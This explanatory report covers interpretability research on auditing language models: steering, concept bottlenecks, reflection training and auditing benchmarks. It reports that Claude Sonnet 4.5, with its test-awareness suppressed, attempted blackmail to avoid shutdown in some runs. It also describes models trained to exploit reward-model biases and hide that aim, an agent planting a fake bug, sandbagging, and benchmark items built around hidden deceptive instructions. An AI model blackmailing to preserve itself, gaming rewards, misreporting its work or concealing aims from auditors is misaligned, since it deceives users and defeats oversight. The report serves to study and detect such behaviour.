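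The side effects also grew when the requests were in a new language. Yang and colleagues made their vectors from English examples and tested them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With difference-of-means vectors, the concept came through as strongly as it did for English requests (a gain of 0.31 in both cases), so measuring that alone would have missed the added side effects. The loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58.

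### Inputs that steering pushes the wrong way

An average score can hide large differences between inputs. Tan and colleagues tested steering on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about models' behaviour. Each question had one answer that showed the behaviour and one that did not. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the model's score for the answer that showed the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. The slope of this difference against steering strength measures how steerable the model is on that question.

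If the slope is 2 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, the average is 0.5, so the vector seems to work even though it pushes the model the wrong way half the time. In several real datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

Some of the variation had nothing to do with the behaviour. On some datasets, the model was much easier to steer towards the answer showing the behaviour when that answer was "A", and on others when it was "B". The researchers had already balanced the data so that this answer was "A" as often as "B", so ordinary balancing can't remove the bias.

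Steering vectors that worked on the original prompts usually still worked when the researchers added new instructions, but less well on average. They transferred best where the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is awkward for auditors, who often steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

An auditor can predict some of these failures before she steers. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) studied 36 similar datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, one of Tan and colleagues' two models. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed the same way. If they point in many directions, their average may not represent any of them. Steering also worked better when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector.

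Braun also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering with a vector is therefore not evidence that the model itself uses that direction.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Steering can help auditors see how a model behaves when it does not recognise a test. A model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested may not behave well in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers have therefore used steering to suppress this suspicion in Claude models and looked at what changed.

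*Verbalizable Representations* reports such an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the test in which an assistant could blackmail the person about to shut it down. The J-lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the scenario. The researchers listed 28 such tokens, including "benchmark" and "simulation", and removed the corresponding directions from the activations at every token, in the layers where the J-lens gives meaningful readings. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each, with and without this edit.

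| Outcome over 180 runs | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| Said in its reasoning that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 | 13 (7%) |

The edited model still declined to blackmail anyone in 167 of 180 runs, and its reasoning generally appealed to ethics rather than to a suspicion that it was being tested. But its 13 blackmail attempts are unlikely to be due to chance. The unedited model made no attempts in 180 runs, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its true rate were above about 1.7% and the runs were independent. The runs came from only six prompts, so they were not fully independent and the true limit is less certain.

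It is harder to show that the loss of suspicion caused the blackmail. Removing 28 directions from every token might impair a model's general judgement, and a comparison with the unedited model can't rule this out. The usual check is to repeat the experiment with random vectors. If they produce as much blackmail, what the chosen directions represent did not matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this check in the experiment with odd and even numbers, where the random vector had less effect.

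Random vectors are a weak control, however, because models may barely respond to them. In an activation with 5,000 entries, 28 random directions account for only about 0.6% of the squared length on average, so removing them barely changes the activation. Adding random vectors is also a weak test, because perceptrons in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5 amplify J-lens directions roughly ten times as much as random ones. A stricter control would remove 28 J-lens directions that are equally strong in the activations but correspond to unrelated words.

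The transcripts give some support to the researchers' interpretation. The unedited model typically began by calling the scenario a test of its ethics. The edited model treated the shutdown as a real threat, and in the 13 cases concluded that blackmail was its only option. General damage to the model would be more likely to cause confused reasoning than to cause this specific change.

The 7% could also underestimate what the model would do if it were fully convinced. The edit removed only the suspicion that the J-lens could express in those 28 tokens, and the model may have represented the rest in some other form. The figure could instead be too high if removing "fictional" did more than restore the model's normal reaction to a real email.

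With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic instead used the difference between the model's activations on two matched prompts, only one of which said that the model was being tested. The researchers subtracted this vector at every layer, trying a range of strengths up to 0.1 times the average length of an activation in the middle of the model. At the highest strength, the output generally remained coherent.

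Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later analysed nine alignment tests from this audit. In three, the suspicion voiced by the model and the suspicion detected by an NLA both fell steadily as the steering became stronger. A steady trend is better evidence of control than a change at one strength, because an accidental disturbance is less likely to produce it. The other six tests showed almost no measurable suspicion before steering, so if the model's behaviour on them stayed the same under steering, an auditor would learn little about whether suspicion affects it.

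### Reports of injected concepts

Models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have added to their activations. In *Verbalizable Representations*, the researchers told a model that they might have implanted a thought and asked it what it detected. While the model processed the user's message, they added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. Across 100 different concepts, the model named the right one in most trials.

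The model said "lightning" only when it had to name the thought, not earlier in its reply, which suggests that the steering did not simply force the word out. But the result depends on the model naming the correct concept. When the researchers injected nothing and began the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant".

They then split vectors for various concepts into their J-space components and the remainders. The J-space components contained only 6% to 7% of the variance but produced correct reports nearly as often as the original J-lens directions. The remainders produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. A model could therefore fail to report an injected concept that still affected it in other ways.

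The researchers also switched off the 1% of attention units that were best at copying J-lens directions from one token to another. The rate of correct reports fell from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units in the same layers did not reduce the rate. The reports therefore depend on a specific route through the model that carries the injected concept from the user's message to the answer.

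This ability could complicate audits that rely on steering, because a model that detects an edit to its activations might use the edit as evidence that it is being tested. The experiment used direct questions about implanted thoughts, so it does not show how often a model would notice an edit without being asked.

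## Training networks to have readable and controllable representations

Steering and related methods work on whatever representations training produced. Developers could instead train a network so that its representations are easier to read and control. They could either design the architecture so that the computation has to pass through parts with known meanings, or keep an ordinary architecture and influence what the network learns.

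### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, and then computes its answer from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested the idea on two tasks. One network graded the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. Both have the form

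ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

where x is the image, ĉ is the list of concept scores and ŷ is the answer. To convert an existing design, developers resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and add a term to the loss:

loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

This requires concept labels for the training images, but not for new ones.

Suppose that f computes severity as 0.5 + 1.5 × (bone spur) + 1 × (narrowing). If the network gives an X-ray a score of 0.8 for a bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing, it predicts a severity of 1.9. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can lower the prediction to 0.7 by setting that score to 0, without having to find a direction or choose a steering strength.

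Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a 0-to-3 scale. Without corrections, the bottleneck reduced accuracy little or not at all on X-rays and somewhat more on birds.

| Model | Knee X-rays, typical error | Birds, wrong species | Birds on switched backgrounds, wrong species |
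|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Bottleneck, f and g trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck, f and g trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |

For the last column, the researchers gave each species its own type of background in training and switched the backgrounds in the test. The bottleneck models relied less on the background because many species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appeared against many backgrounds in training.

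Correcting the network's concept scores does not always help. When λ was too small, the scores no longer matched the concepts well, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error on X-rays. An auditor would not learn this from the model's accuracy alone.

### Leakage through concept scores

A concept score can carry information about things other than the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5", on a dataset that contained no fours or fives. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The true answer to both concepts was always "no", so the second network should have done no better than chance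 (50%), but it was 69% accurate.

The scores are probabilities, and a probability also reflects how close an image comes to being a 4. If a 9 gets a score of 0.03 and a 0 gets 0.001, both scores mean "almost certainly not a 4", but the second network can tell them apart. In terms of mutual information, a concept leaks information about the task when

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the network's score and Y is the answer. Here the true concepts provide 0 bits about whether a digit is odd. An accuracy of 69% implies that the scores provide at least 1 − H(0.69), or about 0.11 bits.

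*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to such graded scores. Rounding 0.03 and 0.001 to 0 would remove the difference between them, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture more about the images than one might expect. Leakage also persisted when they added an unnamed neuron for missing concepts or trained the concept representations to be uncorrelated.

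A leaking score can mislead an auditor. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young" and uses the team name to predict that a person is male. An auditor reading the scores would conclude that the model associates youth with men. If she corrected the score for "young", she would also alter the information about the team.

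Leakage does not reduce accuracy, so researchers have to test for it. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes separate measures for extra information about the task and extra information about other concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the images and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be relying on leakage. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" design, which needs no human concept labels, leaked strongly.

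Some researchers think a certain amount of leakage is worth having. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that lists of concepts are usually incomplete. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a bottleneck model with minimal leakage identified 48% of birds correctly, while a model with 500 additional unnamed neurons identified 73% and had almost equally accurate concept scores.

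People could still correct this second model by hand, because training had penalized it for wrong answers when all the named concepts had their true values. On average, 4.3 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the model with minimal leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than an equally partial explanation of an inaccurate one.

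That is a good argument for someone who wants to identify birds, but it is less reassuring for an auditor, because the extra 25 percentage points of accuracy come from unnamed information. Five large weights can match while hundreds of smaller ones together change the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a problem for neural networks in general.

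### Readable checkpoints in language models

A language model needs far more than 112 concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built a list of more than 33,000 concepts by extracting tags from millions of documents and merging those that meant the same thing. They then trained a model to label over a trillion tokens of text with these concepts. The result is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights and a concept bottleneck between its last layer and its unembedding.

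The bottleneck adds up separate contributions to each token's score. Suppose that after "savings bank", the concept "finance" contributes 2 points to the score for "account", "rivers" contributes −0.5, and a channel for everything without a name contributes 0.3, for a total of 1.8. If an auditor removes "finance", the score falls to −0.2, and she can calculate this before running the model.

The concept module accounts for 4% of Steerling's weights. On average, the model scores within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, but this comparison mixes the module's effect with differences in data and training. In a cleaner test, Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. In larger models, named concepts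 also contributed more to each prediction and the unnamed channel contributed less.

Steerling's bottleneck comes after nearly all of the model's computation, so it shows which concepts led to a word but not how the model arrived at them. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, argues that auditing a language model therefore requires several readable checkpoints in its computation. Each checkpoint would hold a value that people can understand without a separate tool, and the later steps would have to depend on that value. The neural networks between checkpoints could remain opaque.

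In Yang's example, a customer asks an AI agent for a refund. At a checkpoint before the agent pays, an auditor can inspect and change the amount the system has decided on. A chain of thought does not guarantee the same oversight, because a model's answer may not depend on the steps it writes down.

Yang thinks a model that gave up superposition could represent far fewer concepts, so he does not propose making every part of a model readable. Cammarata's evidence that neurons are mostly readable weakens this argument as it applies to neurons, though perhaps not as it applies to the residual stream.

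The proposal includes no experiments, so it is unknown how much it would reduce capability. Yang names the lack of a general vocabulary for the checkpoints as one obstacle. Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s, tried to write down general knowledge as explicit rules but never covered enough. Another difficulty is preventing later steps from bypassing a checkpoint. Koh and colleagues noted that if a model has a second route from input to answer, people can no longer cleanly change one concept, because the second route may carry it too. In the refund example, the payment step might then rely on the agent's original decision and ignore the corrected amount.

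### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself simpler, without choosing any concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream.

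Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. They removed parts of the model, by freezing them at their average activation, for as long as the rest could still do the task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When they instead removed only the circuit, the model performed the task much worse.

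One circuit, with only nine connections, closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention unit uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the closing mark.

Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, and the model would wrongly treat the list as not nested. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake, and they did, both in this model and in ordinary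 models of similar ability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and interpreting each circuit by hand took about a day. They do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated the change across the bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The same procedure had a weaker effect in a second task. Both experiments used a four-layer model.

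*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in ordinary models. An auditor of an ordinary model would still depend on the bridges between that model and a sparse one, and on evidence that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

### Adding or removing a concept during fine-tuning

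Most developers will keep ordinary architectures for the sake of capability, but they can still influence what those architectures learn. The need is greatest in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, which can teach a model unwanted traits along with the intended skill. At run time, developers can suppress a trait by subtracting its persona vector. In preventive steering they do the opposite, adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards:

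h ← h + εv (during fine-tuning only)

An example with one number shows why adding an "evil" vector during fine-tuning can prevent a model from becoming evil. Suppose the model's activations have a value of 0 along the trait's direction, and the new data fit best at a value of 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce 4. If developers add 4, the value already fits the data, so training leaves the weights' contribution at 0. If developers add 6, training pushes the weights' contribution down to −2, and once developers remove the vector, the model shows less of the trait than it did at the start.

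Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, measured this push in a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and found that the vector did reverse the push. But preventive steering still worked to some extent when they removed that part of the training signal, so the example is not a complete explanation.

The model was fine-tuned on malicious advice, and a second model then scored its answers for evil from 0 to 100. The average score was 91.7 without the vector and 33.3 with it. On milder data, the vector reduced the score from 34.3 to 1.3. A random vector of the same length had almost no effect.

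The vector also interfered with harmless learning. In one version of the data, every malicious answer was in capital letters. The model learned to write 99.4% of its text in capitals without the vector, but only 50.8% with it. A stronger vector blocked nearly all of the evil behavior, but also the capitals.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) looked for less obvious effects of preventative steering in three models. When they used it against hallucination, the models' scores for general knowledge and coherence hardly changed. However, the steering vector changed refusals more than hallucination, the trait it was meant to prevent. The share of harmful requests that succeeded on a standard test fell from 61% to 22% in one model and from 91% to 6% in another, while hallucination stayed at 70% or more.

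This side effect was welcome, and the vector may only have repaired damage from the hallucination data, which had made the models much less likely to refuse. With sycophancy, the effects were smaller and their direction varied between safety tests. Each figure comes from a single run. Even so, a developer who measured only the trait and the model's general ability would have missed the side effect.

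Concept ablation fine-tuning removes the unwanted concept instead of adding it. If the concept lies along a single direction d of length one, the edit during training is

h ← h − (d · h)d

The later layers then cannot use the concept while the model learns the new task. The method also blocks the concept in the backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared preventive steering with concept ablation in nine experiments, each with one wanted and one unwanted trait in the same training data. One dataset, for instance, was meant to teach a model to answer in French, but its example answers gave reckless advice about extreme sports. On average, preventive steering gave a better trade-off between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one.

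Their own method did better still on average, though the margins of error were wide. They train a small removable set of weights to produce the unwanted trait, attach it during fine-tuning, and then discard it. For traits that a prompt could not reliably bring out, this method worked in all three experiments and preventive steering worked in two. Both methods, like concept ablation, require developers to know which trait they want to keep out.

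### Choosing where and what a network learns

Developers may also want a model to learn something but keep it in a known place. *Gradient Routing* (2024) does this by controlling which weights each training example can change. The gradient is the list of numbers that tells the training algorithm how to adjust each weight. Gradient routing multiplies parts of it by a mask α that depends on the example. In the simplest case, the update to a weight w is

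w ← w − η α ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss and η sets the size of each step. With α = 1 the weight learns from the example, and with α = 0 it does not. A developer could set α to 1 only in a chosen group of neurons for texts about dangerous viruses. An auditor would then know where to look for that knowledge, and the developer could try removing it by deleting the neurons.

The mask affects learning but not the network's output, so the rest of the network can still use what the chosen neurons compute. Deleting those neurons could therefore damage other abilities. The method also depends on correct labels, because an unlabeled text about viruses would update the weights without the mask. To check whether the knowledge is in the chosen neurons, an auditor would have to delete them and test what knowledge remains.

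Goodfire, the company where Cammarata works, wants to control learning more finely. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of a model trained on texts that solve simple arithmetic in pirate speech. Ordinary training teaches the model both to do arithmetic and to talk like a pirate. The company uses a sparse autoencoder to divide the gradient into parts that correspond to labelled features. For each feature, it multiplies the feature's activation by the dot product of the feature's direction and the gradient, and averages the result over the text. The resulting list of what the text would teach includes pirate speech, but also an encouraging tone and sentences that begin with "So".

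A developer could then say in plain language that she wants the model to learn the arithmetic but not the pirate style, and an algorithm would keep only the matching changes. Goodfire suggests that a language model given a set of written principles could eventually make this choice for every training example. Goodfire's current techniques can shape only fairly simple behaviours and depend on labels from sparse autoencoders, which miss part of what a network represents.

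### Counterfactual reflection training

Anthropic's researchers have tried to change a model's unspoken reasoning by changing only what it would say if interrupted. The idea follows from their work on J-space, the part of an activation that corresponds to words the model is disposed to say. If a model reasons with those representations, teaching it to talk about honesty when interrupted in a given situation should also make it reason about honesty in that situation when it isn't interrupted.

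*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how they tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

1. They took ten thousand tasks, let the model work on each, and stopped it at a random turn. In some cases it had already done something wrong, and in others it was about to have the chance.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
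3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write an answer that applied the relevant ones to the task.
4. They deleted the principles and trained the model to produce the answer from the task and the question alone. The loss covered only the answer, so the model received no direct training on how to carry on with the task.

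They then tested the model on two benchmarks without interrupting it. The first consists of 27 long transcripts in which an agent has failed to find a software bug and planted a fake one. The model has to write a progress report, which scores 0 if the model admits the fabrication and 1 if it presents the bug as real. In the second benchmark, the model plays a professional in 100 scenarios, with hidden instructions to deceive the user (for example, by exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees). An answer scores 0 if the model refuses and tells the user about the instructions, and 1 if it promotes the hidden aim.

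The reflection training made the model much more honest on both benchmarks. After the training, the J-lens also showed words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more often while the model was still reading the prompt. To test whether these representations caused the improvement, the researchers removed the directions for such words, 176 on the first benchmark and 63 on the second.

| Average score (lower is more honest) | Before training | After training | Before training, directions removed | After training, directions removed |
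|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

On the fabricated bugs, removing the directions reversed most of the gain. It did not affect the untrained model's score, so general damage probably doesn't explain the reversal. The result is weaker for hidden instructions, where removing the directions raised the trained model's score by 0.18 but also raised the untrained model's by 0.10. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the improvement remained. Some of what remained may depend on words outside the list, or on changes that the J-lens cannot detect.

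The experiment is good evidence that training a model's answers to one question can change its behaviour when nobody asks that question. How much of the change depends on the interruptions is less clear. Training on ten thousand essays about honesty might have made the model more honest even if the essays had not interrupted tasks, and training on the same essays without the tasks would help to settle this. Both benchmarks also concern honesty, which many of the reflection questions mention directly.

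### Whether to train on interpretability signals

Advocates say these methods give developers direct control over what a model learns. Goodfire contrasts this with the usual practice of training a model, testing it, adjusting the data and trying again, which corrects only the problems that the tests reveal. Critics reply that training on an interpretability measure can teach a network to score well on the measure without changing the underlying behaviour, which would make the measure unreliable for auditors.

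The objection applies more strongly to concept bottlenecks than to preventive steering. Developers train a bottleneck's concept scores to match labels, while preventive steering uses a concept's direction but has no term in its loss for the reading along that direction. The forum post *Steerling-8B* accordingly calls Steerling an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique" and suggests that its concepts may not really affect its decisions. Steerling's design partly answers this, because anyone can measure exactly how much each concept contributes to a token's score. Tests for leakage are still needed to check whether a concept's name describes everything its score carries.

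Reflection training is an intermediate case. Its loss is computed only on text, but it changes what the model is disposed to say, which is what the J-lens measures. After this training, an auditor who sees "honest" in the J-lens should give it less weight than she would have before, unless removing the word's direction also changes the model's behavior.

Goodfire acknowledges the critics' concern but thinks the risk depends on how developers use the signal. To reduce hallucinations, it trained a model by reinforcement learning with rewards from a probe that read a frozen copy of the model, which training could not change. The company reports that hallucinations fell and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one behaviour and comes from a company developing the technique.

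The dispute also affects Amodei's hope that interpretability can serve as an independent check on finished models. Goodfire suggests, as a hypothetical, using some tools for training and keeping others for testing. Tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, could guide training, which requires constant readings, while slower ones, such as activation oracles, could examine the model once before release. Goodfire concedes that different tools may not be fully independent, because many of the most successful ones rest on the same assumption about how networks represent concepts. An auditor would therefore need to know which tools a developer had used in training and how closely her own resembled them.

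## What audits with these tools have found

To measure whether an auditing tool works, researchers train a flaw into a model, called a model organism, and ask people or AI agents who don't know the flaw to find it. They can't score audits of ordinary models this way because they don't already know those models' flaws.

### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a contest built around a flaw that chatbot training could produce. Developers train chatbots partly on scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that knew about these mistakes could exploit them to get higher scores.

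The researchers made up 52 biases, or mistakes in how reward models score responses. One was that reward models give high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. Nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the belief that reward models reward them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models. At first the model readily admitted this aim, and the researchers trained it to stop admitting it.

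Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing any of this. After they had explored freely for a while, the organisers gave each team one of the odd behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason.

Three of the four teams identified the cause and the list of biases. All three had the training data, and their breakthrough was finding the few documents about reward models. They could then read the list there or ask the model for it. The fourth team failed without access to the data.

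The teams found clues in several ways. When auditors asked the model to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they started its answer with a fake private note about what not to mention, it sometimes continued the note by mentioning reward models. The fastest researcher succeeded in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the features it activated, and found one that responded to text about reward-model biases.

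Anthropic also gave the same sentence to an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning. The search found the incriminating documents just as well as the SAE, which had seemed to reveal something the model was hiding.

The SAE did better on the harder problem of explaining why the model wrote the chocolate omelette recipe when the auditor has only the recipe. Searching the training data for similar text turns up more recipes. Some of the SAE features active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model biases. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate, which searching the training data can't show.

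Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams. It also notes that the three successful teams relied on a small set of documents behind the flaw, and that a real flaw may not have such a set.

### A replica that kept its secret better

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the flawed model from Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. They then tried two black-box methods that had revealed something about reward-model biases in the original. Making the original model write the user's next message had worked in 1.2% of attempts, and having it continue a third-person account of the assistant's strange behaviour had worked in 11.4%. On the replica, after training to resist questioning, both rates were close to zero.

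An SAE that Goodfire had trained on the ordinary Llama model gave a better clue. One of its features was active wherever the replica exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film or by writing a number with needless decimals. The feature was also active on the documents about the biases.

An auditor might still have overlooked this feature. In the ordinary Llama model, it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its label would not have suggested a hidden objective. The researchers found it among the 20 strongest features at the start of the assistant's replies, but they knew what they were looking for. They did not run a contest, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team without that knowledge.

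### Auditing with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the original flawed model to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs). The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the 2025 contest. To succeed, the auditor had to show that the flawed model had knowledge of its biases as a documented phenomenon.

In an earlier experiment, AI auditors succeeded when the SAE's training text included the invented documents and failed when it did not, so the SAE may have served mainly as an index to those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both their SAE and their NLA on general text without the documents.

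| What the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| No training data | Wins rose from under 3% to between 12% and 15% | No reliable gain |
| Only the text from the first stage of training | No gain, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All the training data | More wins | No reliable gain |

The percentages come from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical successful audit without access to the training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these descriptions identified the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The NLA was not trained on the invented documents, but its describer began as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from them. Auditors of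 a real model could build an NLA the same way.

The second and third rows show that agents with only the first-stage text, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents with all the data. The latter mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause of bad behaviour.

A win rate of 12% to 15% is low, though repeated audits could improve the odds of finding the right answer. If each audit had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 75% of the time. But the auditor would have no answer key for checking which of the ten reports was right.

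The NLA helped agents connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, whereas NLAs for the usual layer, two thirds of the way through, mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have the earlier work that told the researchers where to look.

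The scoring may also have helped the NLA somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier rubric undervalued evidence from a model's internals, so they extended it to give credit for that evidence. They checked the new rubric against 22 reports they had graded by hand and finalized it before grading all the runs.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on one flawed model can't show whether it works in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 flawed models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, some quietly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

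Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described it. To teach concealment, they trained the model on evasive answers, and in the stronger version they also penalised confessions. Before concealment training, models taught through documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those taught through conversations on about 9%. The researchers report that the stronger version reduced both rates to 2% or less.

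The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most configurations it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, which succeeded if any guess was right. With 13 configurations and 16 runs for each model, the comparison covers more than 11,000 audits.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
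| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. One of them, text completion, drops the chat format and has the model continue raw text. The tools helped little until a second model wrote many varied prompts for them and returned all the results. On its own, the agent did not use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

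The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, an SAE, the logit lens and activation oracles. How much they helped depended on how the researchers had trained the flawed model. On models taught through documents with the weaker concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models taught through conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Agents did three to four percentage points worse with white-box tools than with chat alone against the stronger concealment training.

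Internal evidence clearly helped in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with activation oracles. The SAE showed features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the best black-box tools succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

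Agents often failed to use accurate evidence. For models that cheat at programming by writing code to fit the test cases, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and never tested for cheating. Petri's black-box summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but agents mistook it for sycophancy. Agents also investigated faults that didn't exist, because models steered towards honesty confessed to them.

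AuditBench probably understates what white-box tools could do for a skilled auditor. Its auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when the study appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the same tools. The SAE, logit lens and activation oracles were applied only to activations from 50 general prompts. A model that changes its behaviour when a user mentions Anthropic may show nothing unusual on those prompts, and no white-box tool helped the auditor find that behaviour. Auditors could choose the prompts more carefully, but they would need some idea of which ones to try.

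### Hidden ability and comparison with an earlier model

Outputs are less informative when a model hides an ability instead of a habit. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute held an auditing game about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test of ability. Black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues. This makes sense, because a model that fails a question on purpose can write exactly what a weaker model would write. Any difference between the two would then be in the computation behind the answer.

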